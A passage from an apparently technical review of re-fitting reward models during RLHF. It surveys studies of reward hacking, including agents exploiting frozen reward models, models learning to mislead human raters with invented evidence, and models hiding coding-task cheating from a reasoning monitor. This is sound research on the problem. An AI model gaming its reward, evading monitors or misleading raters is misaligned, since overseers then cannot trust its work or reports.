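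The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent benefited from every label from the start, so its task should have been easier. It did not do significantly better than the agents trained with re-fitting in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the agent found behaviour that greatly increased the predicted reward while lowering the game score.

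When the reward model was re-fitted, the labeller could mark down behaviour that exploited it as soon as that behaviour became common in the agent's play. Performance still fell at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but these falls were temporary. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

Unlike the original runs, the frozen runs had no new labels and began with a new agent. They failed in three games that the researchers had chosen for being hard to explore, so a new agent could easily take a different route from the one the labeller had seen.

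### Reward models that work for only one agent

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked more closely at what happens to the new agent. In one test, on a simulated running task called HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between collections of labels. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

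More training between collections made the original agents better and the new agents worse. The researchers hypothesize that an agent that trains for longer soon runs well most of the time, so nearly all the labelled clips show good running. The reward model then has little data on how to get from bad running to good, which is what a new agent has to learn first. They did not find the same trend in a simpler environment, so it may depend on the task.

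The simpler environment had two rooms, and agents earned reward by staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely left that room, so the labels contained almost no information about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes assigned places there a higher reward than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many scored close to zero. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents did about equally well with one reward model or five, so their performance did not reveal the fault.

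A reward model can be good enough for training the policy that supplied its data and still score another policy's outputs wrongly. This may not matter if the developers only want to train the original policy and continue in small steps from the outputs that were labelled. It matters more if they restart the policy in every round, because the policy then goes back to producing kinds of outputs that the latest labels no longer cover. Developers who restart the policy therefore have a reason to keep the old labels.

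### Fresh data without extra data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied re-fitting to a language model with 52 billion parameters. They first tested how far they could trust a reward model without re-fitting it. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model on each half and trained a policy against one of the two. The reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers attributed this gap to a lack of data on high-scoring answers.

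The researchers had crowdworkers chat with the latest policies and choose between two answers at each turn. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, re-fitted the reward model and trained a new policy. Each new policy started from the initial model, not from the previous week's policy. They deployed several policies at once because optimization reduces the variety of a policy's answers.

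Crowdworkers preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the new policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore compared two runs with the same settings and total amount of data.

| Source of the compared answers | Original data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | About 44,000 comparisons | About 15,000 |
| Initial model, with an early reward model picking the best of several answers | None | About 15,000 |
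| Policies from the weekly rounds | None | About 15,000 |

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, so the benefit did not come from having more comparisons. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the weekly rounds, because another third of the mixed data came from picking the initial model's best answer, usually out of 16. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the crowdworkers had probably become better at the task by the time they labelled the later answers.

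After the last round, the reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices in 74% of comparisons between the initial model's answers, 70% of those between best-of-several answers, and 67% of those between answers from the weekly policies. All three figures come from the same model, fitted on all three kinds of data, so the decline does not show a reward model going out of date. Bai and colleagues conclude that good answers are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones.

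If so, the error in each round may grow as the policy improves, even with fresh labels every time. Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean larger errors in score, because a small error is enough to misrank two answers of nearly equal quality. But crowdworkers' ratings of the weekly policies also differed from the reward model's predictions, and the researchers attributed a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift, which weekly re-fitting had not removed.

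### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested re-fitting more systematically, with much smaller models. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and then optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. They also used the gold model to measure the results. They ran each variant with eight random seeds, except for one variant that had four.

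The variants differed in three choices:

| Choice in each round | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' pooled; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model's score; the average score of all reward models so far; the lowest of their scores; the score of a single model with their averaged parameters |
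| Starting policy | The initial policy; the latest policy; a policy with parameters between those at the start and end of the previous round |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial one kept a positive gold score at these distances, whichever labels the researchers used. Pooling all the labels gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds was slightly better than using only the latest labels.

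Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as many comparisons as the first, which would help even without re-fitting. But the variant that used only the latest labels had the same number of comparisons in every round, and it also improved greatly over the first round. Fresh data therefore helped even when the amount of data stayed the same, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. Adding the comparisons from earlier rounds helped further.

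Combining reward models was less useful than combining labels. With 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the parameters did much better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, using the average score or the lowest score came close to matching combined labels by the fourth round. Both of these methods need every earlier reward model to score each answer, so they also take more compute as the number of rounds grows.

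The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most variants gained little after the third, contrary to Gao and colleagues' formula for k rounds. Every variant still showed slight overoptimization after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, because similar averages can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy had gone far enough.

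The convergence theorem for repeated retraining gives no assurance that the reward model was approaching a stable point, even though the plateau might suggest it was. As Wolf and colleagues note, a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy, which violates the theorem's sensitivity condition.

The first round may also have been an unusually weak baseline. Its reward model was trained on only about 1,000 comparisons, half the number Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. That threshold may not apply to different models and data, but a poor first reward model would make large early gains less surprising.

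### Restarting or continuing

The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the initial policy every round was the most robust option, and continuing from the latest policy was the worst. Policies trained by continuing overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, despite new labels each round. Starting partway between the initial and latest policies gave steady improvement, but it did not catch up with restarting, and the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

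Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a loss of variety. After long optimization, a policy gives much the same answers each time, so it rarely produces a better one for the reward model to reinforce. The moving reference probably contributes too, because it carries the effects of earlier reward models' errors into later rounds. Restarting avoids this by keeping the reference fixed.

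Restarting is therefore quite different from the loop of small steps. Each round trains the policy from the initial model again, and only the reward model retains information from earlier rounds. Since Bai and colleagues also restarted, their experiment and the best results of Wolf and colleagues support re-fitting the reward model but provide little evidence for taking many small steps. Restarting also has drawbacks, because developers must repeat the full optimization each time and the policy can move only as far from the initial model as one round takes it.

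The poor results of continuing rather than restarting are not strong evidence against small steps either. Each round was long and had a KL penalty of only 0.0001, so the policies could go well past the point where the gold score began to fall. Ending rounds before this point would have left less damage to undo, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for developers who do not restart. The continuing policies also learned from reward models fitted on fixed-size samples of the labels, while the best restarting variant pooled all of them. The Atari agents continued throughout training with a reward model that kept all its labels, and they recovered from their temporary falls.

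### Re-weighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues got better results by continuing from the latest policy, even though they re-weighted old labels instead of collecting new ones. After every 100,000 training samples, they re-fitted the reward model to the old labels with updated weights and made the latest policy the new reference.

The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred each policy's answers to reference answers. The third column shows results for another method that also re-fits the reward model on the current policy's answers, but with artificial labels instead of new judgments from the gold model. The last column shows results for re-weighting with three stages of training.

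| Task and model | No re-fitting | Artificial labels | Re-weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | Not tested | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | Not tested | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

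Re-weighting beat standard training in all six cases, though the gains in chat were small. Artificial labels made the results worse in three of four cases, which suggests that data on the current policy's answers help little if the labels add no information about the true objective. Only the first row averages several runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the reference rather than from the re-weighting. In a separate run with the smallest Pythia model, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. Lowering the KL penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method.

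The weights were also very mild. To stop a few comparisons from dominating the fit, the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001. A comparison with an original weight of a million counts only 1.4% more than one with a weight of 1. A power of 0.03 would make it count 51% more, but stronger weighting did not give consistently better results. Either very slight re-weighting is enough to produce the benefit, or most of the benefit comes from something else in the procedure.

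The policies usually kept improving in the third stage, while Wolf and colleagues' policies got worse when they continued. One likely reason is that the improving policies had a stronger KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.0001, although the two reward scales may differ. That would support the idea that continuing works if the policy has not moved too far by the end of a round.

However, re-fitting after every 100,000 samples gave clearly better results than re-fitting after 50,000 or 25,000. PPO relies on a second network that predicts the reward a policy will receive, and Ackermann and colleagues reset this network at each re-fitting. They suspect that short rounds therefore leave the policy learning from poor predictions much of the time. A method without such a network might not have this problem.

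### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Meta has run many more rounds on a much larger system, though without the controls of these experiments. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta built for conversations with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, annotators compared answers in recent conversations, and the team re-fitted its reward models before training the next version. The stated goal was to increase user engagement.

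This procedure falls between restarting and continuing. Training started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, but in the first stage the model learned to imitate highly rated answers from models the team had built the same way. A new version could therefore inherit behaviour from earlier ones without their parameters.

Before the public launch, human raters preferred each new version to the one before it in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The reward models had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%, so they overestimated every improvement for which the team reports both figures. The small gains still added up. The third version won 37.4% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and the seventh won 46.2%.

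After the launch, the team tested each version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight new versions increased engagement. With the other, version 12, the share of users who engaged barely changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. On conversations with ordinary users, the reward model rated version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while 50% to 65% was typical for successful versions. On conversations with internal testers, it rated them higher only 43.7% of the time.

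Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too far, into a region where the reward model was unreliable. Even after eleven earlier versions, the twelfth reward model was not safe to optimize without limit. The team has since aimed to keep the reward model's preference for a new version at about 60%, and below 65%. This also limits each step, but by restricting the predicted improvement instead of the KL divergence. The team treats a large disagreement between the two sets of conversations as a second warning.

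The live tests also worked somewhat like the ratio test in numerical optimization, because they measured the actual gain and could expose a bad step. Version 14, built after the team had learned from this failure, increased the two engagement measures by 8.8% and 11.2%. The results don't show how much of this gain came from re-fitting or from the limit, because the team also changed its data and training methods and never ran a version with a frozen reward model for comparison.

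### When correct labels and small steps still fail

None of these experiments used steps as small as those in the loop. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a simulation, with no language model, whose steps were closer to that size. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the true objective had a single peak. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 small gradient steps. The researchers then labelled five new points with their exact true values and updated the reward model, a small neural network, on the 50 most recently labelled points.

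The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it, although every label was correct. This failure was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true objective, and larger reward models often did much better. The set-up may also have made slopes hard to learn, because the policy's random exploration shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, making the labelled points more and more alike. A reward model can fit the values of 50 nearly identical points well and still get the slope wrong, and the optimizer follows the slope.

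Gauthier and colleagues explain the failure differently. An ordinary optimizer treats the reward model as fixed, although its own outputs will determine how the reward model changes. They argue that this lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors, and that retraining on the resulting outputs can reinforce those errors. Their remedy adds a correction to the reward:

−γ · (predicted reward − true value) · (sensitivity of the prediction)²

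Here γ sets the strength of the correction, and the sensitivity is how strongly the predicted reward depends on the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of outputs that the model overrates and raises the reward of outputs that it underrates. It is largest when retraining on an output would change its score a lot.

With this correction, the policy reached the peak. But calculating the correction requires the true value of each output, and having those values makes a proxy less necessary. The researchers therefore proposed estimating it from the last two versions of the reward model. If re-fitting has just lowered an output's score, the earlier score was probably too high, so the estimated correction lowers the reward further.

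The researchers tried both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, using another language model as the labeller. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. A third language model then compared each version's answers to 817 questions with those from ordinary re-fitting. Excluding ties, it preferred the version with access to the labeller's preferences 63.2% of the time, and the version that used the estimate 54.6% of the time. The reward model was again limited, because the researchers retrained only its final layer. All the policies learned from re-fitted reward models, so the test does not show whether a frozen one would have done worse.

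## Does the policy find new exploits after each repair?

Retraining a reward model on examples of a known exploit can stop it from rewarding that exploit, but further optimization then leads the policy to produce more of whatever else the model overrates. The policy could therefore keep finding new exploits as long as errors remain or repairs introduce new ones.

### A single repair

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested one such repair. The policy, a language model with 35 billion parameters, wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The researchers measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

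During 200 steps of training against the original reward model, the policy's MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, while the reward model's score kept rising. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. In a parallel run, another language model listed 20 faults that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once or lecturing the patient on how a technique works. By the end of training, more than 90% of the policy's replies had at least one of these faults.

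The researchers then built about 15,000 new comparisons aimed at the listed faults. Each paired a preferred reply that had none of these faults with a rejected reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these comparisons to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new model, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

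Baldo and colleagues describe the faults in the new run as mostly different from the earlier ones, but the two lists overlap considerably. Both include stacked questions, questions with ready-made options, long restatements of what the patient has just said, and unrequested explanations of clinical reasoning. Other faults were new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original faults made replies longer, so the new comparisons may have fixed some errors in the reward model but created another by training it to score short replies too highly.

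This was a weak form of re-fitting, because nobody made new judgments of the policy's replies. A language model supplied the list of faults, and the preferred replies also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. An exploit missing from the list would have raised a reply's score, making that reply more likely to be used as a good example. The researchers repaired the reward model only once and then froze it. Their result shows that one repair of this kind was not enough, but they didn't test repeated labelling.

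### Searching for exploits in advance

Developers can also look for a reward model's flaws before they train the policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a language model to find answers that a frozen reward model overrates. At the same time, they trained a classifier, the auditor, to recognize such answers from the reward model's internal activity. The language model also earned reward for evading the auditor, so each had to adapt to the other. A store of exploits that the auditor had missed helped keep it from forgetting old exploits as it learned new ones.

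The researchers compared retraining the reward model once on the exploits with leaving it unchanged and letting the auditor reduce the reward for suspicious answers throughout the policy's training. One test measured sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sycophancy rate was 67.6% after ordinary training, 43.1% with the retrained reward model, and 36.4% with the auditor.

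Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy eventually finding ways around a one-time repair. But they had also frozen the auditor before this stage, so the comparison does not show that continual repair works better. The auditor may have done better because it reads the reward model's internal activity, which differed between good answers and exploits even when both scored high.

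### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, does repair the reward continually. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, and can propose a penalty for a fault that the reward model appears to encourage. A smaller language model checks every answer against the current list of penalties. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

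The researchers tested Dynalize on counselling and on creative writing, where another benchmark scored stories from 0 to 100.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

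The penalties raised the peak and prevented most of the decline in both tasks. They also improved results with the retrained reward model. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but two other language models gave similar verdicts on the counselling runs.

New faults kept appearing throughout training. In the counselling run, Dynalize added six penalties in the first 50 steps and six in the last 50. The faults were less varied than the number of penalties suggests, because several penalties describe much the same habit of explaining techniques at length. Still, the policy had not clearly stopped finding new exploits by step 200. Quality nevertheless remained well above its level in the run without penalties.

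Frequent repair is only one possible reason for this success. A penalty lowers the reward for a fault directly, whereas 15,000 extra comparisons have to do so by changing a reward model that is also fitted to 30,000 older comparisons. The penalties also use the judgment of a language model that the policy's training does not change.

### Re-fitting at every step

Frequent re-fitting can fail as well. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator against a reward model that scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal format. This avoids the computation needed to produce finished frames, but it gives the generator a very direct way to exploit the score. With a frozen reward model and no other restraint, videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100.

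CoRe, the researchers' method, updates part of the reward model on fresh samples before every update of the generator, ten times in the standard set-up. The researchers compared it with a frozen reward model, this time with some restraint on the generator. They also compared it with an unanchored version, which re-fits the reward model but lacks two anchors described below. One measure of exploitation is the share of test videos with noticeable motion. The table also gives a standard score for image quality.

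| Version | Training step | Videos with motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 68.1% | 67.9 |
| Frozen reward model | 500 | 54.2% | 67.1 |
| Frozen reward model | 1,000 | 27.8% | 64.2 |
| Unanchored, higher learning rate | 350 | 83.7% | 62.7 |
| Unanchored, higher learning rate | 450 | 16.7% | 57.6 |
| Unanchored, lower learning rate | 300 | 89.7% | 63.8 |
| Unanchored, lower learning rate | 750 | 19.4% | 62.1 |
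| Anchored | 600 | 86.7% | 64.4 |

The unanchored version produced more motion at first, then almost none. Its nearly static videos scored well on other measures, such as whether a subject looks the same from one frame to the next, so averaging the measures would partly hide the failure.

The lower learning rate made each generator update smaller and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. The first 200 steps trained only the reward model, so the faster run reached 16.7% after 250 generator updates and the slower run reached 19.4% after 550. The slower run took 2.2 times as many updates at a learning rate 2.5 times lower, so the total length of the updates was similar in both runs, as we would expect if smaller steps lead to the same exploit more slowly. However, the researchers measured only a few checkpoints, so the slower run could have collapsed well before step 750.

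### What the anchors add

In the unanchored version, the generator was trained to reach a fixed score of 0.9. The reward model gave both real and generated videos scores of about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and every update pushed it to raise its score further. CoRe replaces the fixed target with the score of a real video for the same prompt. On 44% of updates, the generated video scored at least as high as the real one, so the reward added no pressure to raise the score.

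A second anchor pulls the generated video's internal features towards those of the real one. This helps when the reward model gives good and bad videos similar scores, because a generated video can then match the real one's score without matching its quality.

To separate the two effects, Su and colleagues started several runs from the same partly trained generator. After 100 updates with the fixed target, 56.9% of videos had motion. With the real video's score as the target, the share was 69.4%, close to the original generator's. Adding the second anchor raised the share to between 81.9% and 84.7%, slightly below the 86.7% in the paper's main results.

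Real videos also help to train the reward model, which learns in each update to score a good real video above both a generated video and a poor real one. If it were trained only to score real videos above generated ones, it could succeed by detecting traces of the generator that have nothing to do with quality. Scoring good real videos above poor ones requires it to keep learning what makes one video better than another.

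According to Su and colleagues, the anchored and unanchored versions differ only in the generator's objective. If so, the unanchored reward model was also trained on good and poor real videos, but this did not prevent the generator from collapsing while it was trained toward an unreachable score.

The evidence for the anchored version is limited. The researchers followed it only to step 600, and they recorded the slower unanchored run's collapse at step 750. The anchored version also produced lower-quality images than the original generator. The second anchor may be partly responsible, because it makes the generator imitate the appearance of the real training videos as well as their motion, and those videos had fairly low resolution.

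### A reward model tied to known answers

Mathematics offers a firmer outside standard. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained small language models to solve mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model read each problem, its reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimated whether the solution was correct. At every training step, the researchers updated the policy and then the reward model:

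1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy learns from these scores.
3. A program compares the solutions' final answers with the reference answer, and the method picks one solution that the program accepts.
4. A language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new answer does not match.
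5. The reward model learns to score the correct solution above the altered one.

The program is strict about format, so it misses many correct solutions but rarely accepts a wrong one. In a test on 1,098 solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct. Those 345 were only 63% of the 549 correct solutions in the test. Cooper therefore uses the program to choose positive examples and the reward model to score all the other solutions.

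The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B parameters | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper gives 38.9% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but its five benchmark scores average 29.2%.)

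With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one benchmark fell abruptly after about 120 steps, while its training reward jumped to nearly the maximum. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout, but accuracy was just as steady in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, where the repair failed. A fixed test set mostly measures errors on answers written before the latest policy existed, so it is weak evidence of whether that policy can exploit the reward model.

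Cooper's advantage over the checking program alone was only about half a percentage point, so most of its improvement over the original policy was available without a learned reward model. The experiment provides little evidence about tasks where no such program exists. Cooper's negative examples are altered versions of correct solutions, so the reward model is never trained directly on wrong solutions that have fooled it. Training on the altered solutions was enough to prevent collapse here, but it might miss exploits that look very different from a correct solution with a wrong ending.

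### Frequency or an outside standard?

These experiments differ both in how often the proxy changes and in what decides whether an answer is good.

| Experiment | Changes to the proxy | Outside standard during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues, retrained reward model | One, before training | None | Quality rose, then fell |
| Baldo and colleagues, penalties | Up to one new penalty every 5 steps | A separate language model | Small decline from a higher peak |
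| Su and colleagues, unanchored | Every generator update | Real videos, mainly for the reward model | Collapse |
| Su and colleagues, anchored | Every generator update | Real videos for both models | No collapse by step 600 |
| Hong and colleagues | Every training step | Reference answers | Accuracy improved |

The unanchored video model collapsed despite constant updates, so frequent re-fitting alone did not prevent failure. Applying an outside standard only beforehand was not enough either. In the mathematics experiment, the policy exploited a frozen reward model that had been trained on about 59,000 solutions, which a program and a language model had checked against reference answers. The successful methods kept applying an outside standard to the policy's current outputs. No experiment varied the re-fitting frequency and the use of an outside standard independently, so their relative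 importance is uncertain.

Without such a standard, the policy and its evaluator can end up relying on the same shortcuts, which Wang and colleagues call shared blind spots. In the extreme case, a reward model is re-fitted only on labels it produced. It already fits those labels perfectly, so re-fitting does not change it, however inaccurate its scores for the policy's answers are. Re-fitting mostly on its own labels has a similar effect, because few of them contradict its errors.

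Even an initially independent evaluator can lose its value once the policy trains against it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. The monitor worked well until the researchers made its verdict part of the reward. Models then learned to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning. Dynalize also makes a language model's verdicts part of the reward, so longer training might produce faults that the judging model does not recognize.

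### Do the exploits run out?

The number of exploits can be finite when they come from a few specific mistakes. In an early run of *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained models on software tasks, 43% of the rewarded attempts on one set of tasks came from copying reference solutions that the developers had accidentally left within reach. The developers removed the leaks they had identified, protected the test files, and tightened a lenient language-model grader that had contributed to repeated collapses in reward. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. Each leak only had to be found and removed once, but a hundred stable steps do not rule out exploits that nobody had noticed.

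*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides more systematic support. Its method learns a correction to add to a human-written reward function. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and re-fits the correction on all the comparisons so far. The fitting procedure is biased toward lowering the reward for bad behaviour rather than raising it for good behaviour, because many exploits come from rewards that are too high.

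The researchers prove that, for a version with extra exploration, the total shortfall relative to the best policy over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T. The average shortfall per round therefore tends to zero, roughly halving each time the number of rounds quadruples. The proof makes the same assumptions about features and random label noise as Xiong and colleagues' proof for pooled labels. Under these assumptions, each informative comparison narrows down a fixed set of unknown weights, so the policy eventually has little left to exploit.

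A simpler version of the method beat the reference policy and matched or beat all the alternatives on four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and watering tomatoes), with labels simulated from the true reward. The researchers then froze the repaired rewards and optimized policies against them for longer. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually fell in the insulin task. The repairs had removed the exploits that the policy had found so far, but not all those it could find with longer optimization.

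The opposing argument is that a reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so it inevitably gives some good and bad answers the same score. Wang and colleagues expect stronger optimization to find these cases. A repair teaches the model to tell some of these answers apart, but a model of limited size cannot distinguish them all. Changing its scores for one kind of answer may also distort its scores for another. Wolf and colleagues still saw slight overoptimization after four rounds of fresh labels.

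In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated real regulations. A language model learned to propose strategies that scored well under a set of written rules, and whenever it exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it. In five simulations that ran for 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes until the end, although its highest scores mostly came early. In other simulations, where the researchers had planted the loopholes, discoveries levelled off much sooner.

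Many of the later strategies used an old loophole in ways that complied with the wording of the new rules. The rules excluded particular strategies but did not change how outcomes were scored, so the model still gained from any variation the rules did not cover. Adding such rules is closer to adding penalties than to re-fitting a reward model. A re-fitted reward model could, in principle, learn to score the whole family of strategies low if the labels covered enough variations to show what they had in common.

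The harm can stay limited even if the exploits never run out. Suppose that each round of optimization adds c points of overrating, and that re-fitting then removes a share w of the total. If E is the overrating left after a round, the next round leaves (1 − w)(E + c), and the total settles at

c(1 − w)/w

The overrating settles at c if w is 50% and at 9c if w is 10%. If w is zero, it grows without limit. Steps half as long might add only half as much overrating per round, which would halve the final level if re-fitting still removed the same share. If re-fitting removes nothing, halving the step length only doubles the number of rounds needed to reach the same overrating.

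## What if the fresh labels are wrong in the same way?

Re-fitting corrects a reward model only where the fresh labels differ from its scores. If raters overrate the same answers as the reward model, re-fitting on their new labels leaves the error in place.

### Two gaps

Let U be the true value of an answer, r the reward model's score for it, and h the score that best reproduces the choices of the label source. The amount by which the reward model overrates the answer then has two parts:

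r − U = (r − h) + (h − U)

Fresh labels record how the label source judges the current policy's answers, so re-fitting on them can shrink r − h, the gap between the reward model and the label source. But it cannot shrink h − U, the gap between the label source and the true objective, because the labels carry no separate information about U. In the earlier worked example with biased labels, re-fitting closed r − h and the optimizer still converged to the wrong point.

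In simulations with a gold reward model, h − U is zero by design, because the gold score stands in for the true objective. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and it applies equally to the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Bai and colleagues used human labels, but crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the finished policies, so exploiting a weakness they shared would have counted as an improvement.

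### The robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots with much the same loop as the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the system repeatedly had people compare the clips it was least certain how to rank.

In one task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that people saw the scene from a single angle. A fake grasp looked much like a real one, so more comparisons would probably have repeated the mistake. Asking people about cases where the reward model is uncertain doesn't help much either, because the model becomes confident about behaviour that people consistently approve of.

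The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Giving raters better information is the most direct remedy, but someone has to notice what the raters are missing and find a way to show it to them.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

With language models, it can be harder to identify what raters are missing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared raters' judgments with known correct answers on two tasks:

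- **Reading questions.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

The raters earned more for correct judgments. They assessed answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit. They also tried one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the students, who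 wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

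Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. In programming, incorrect programs often passed every test a student wrote, and were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, so the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

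Wen and colleagues kept each reward fixed, so they did not test re-fitting, but their results suggest how useful fresh labels would have been. In the first row, raters judging the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than guessing. Labels for the original model's answers would have been more accurate. The usual argument for re-fitting assumes instead that labels for the current policy's answers are the most useful.

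One possible remedy is to have other models help the raters. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes doing this in stages. Developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge alone. The assistant then helps people evaluate a more capable model, which can help evaluate the next one. To help people evaluate a novel, for example, assistants might summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess character development.

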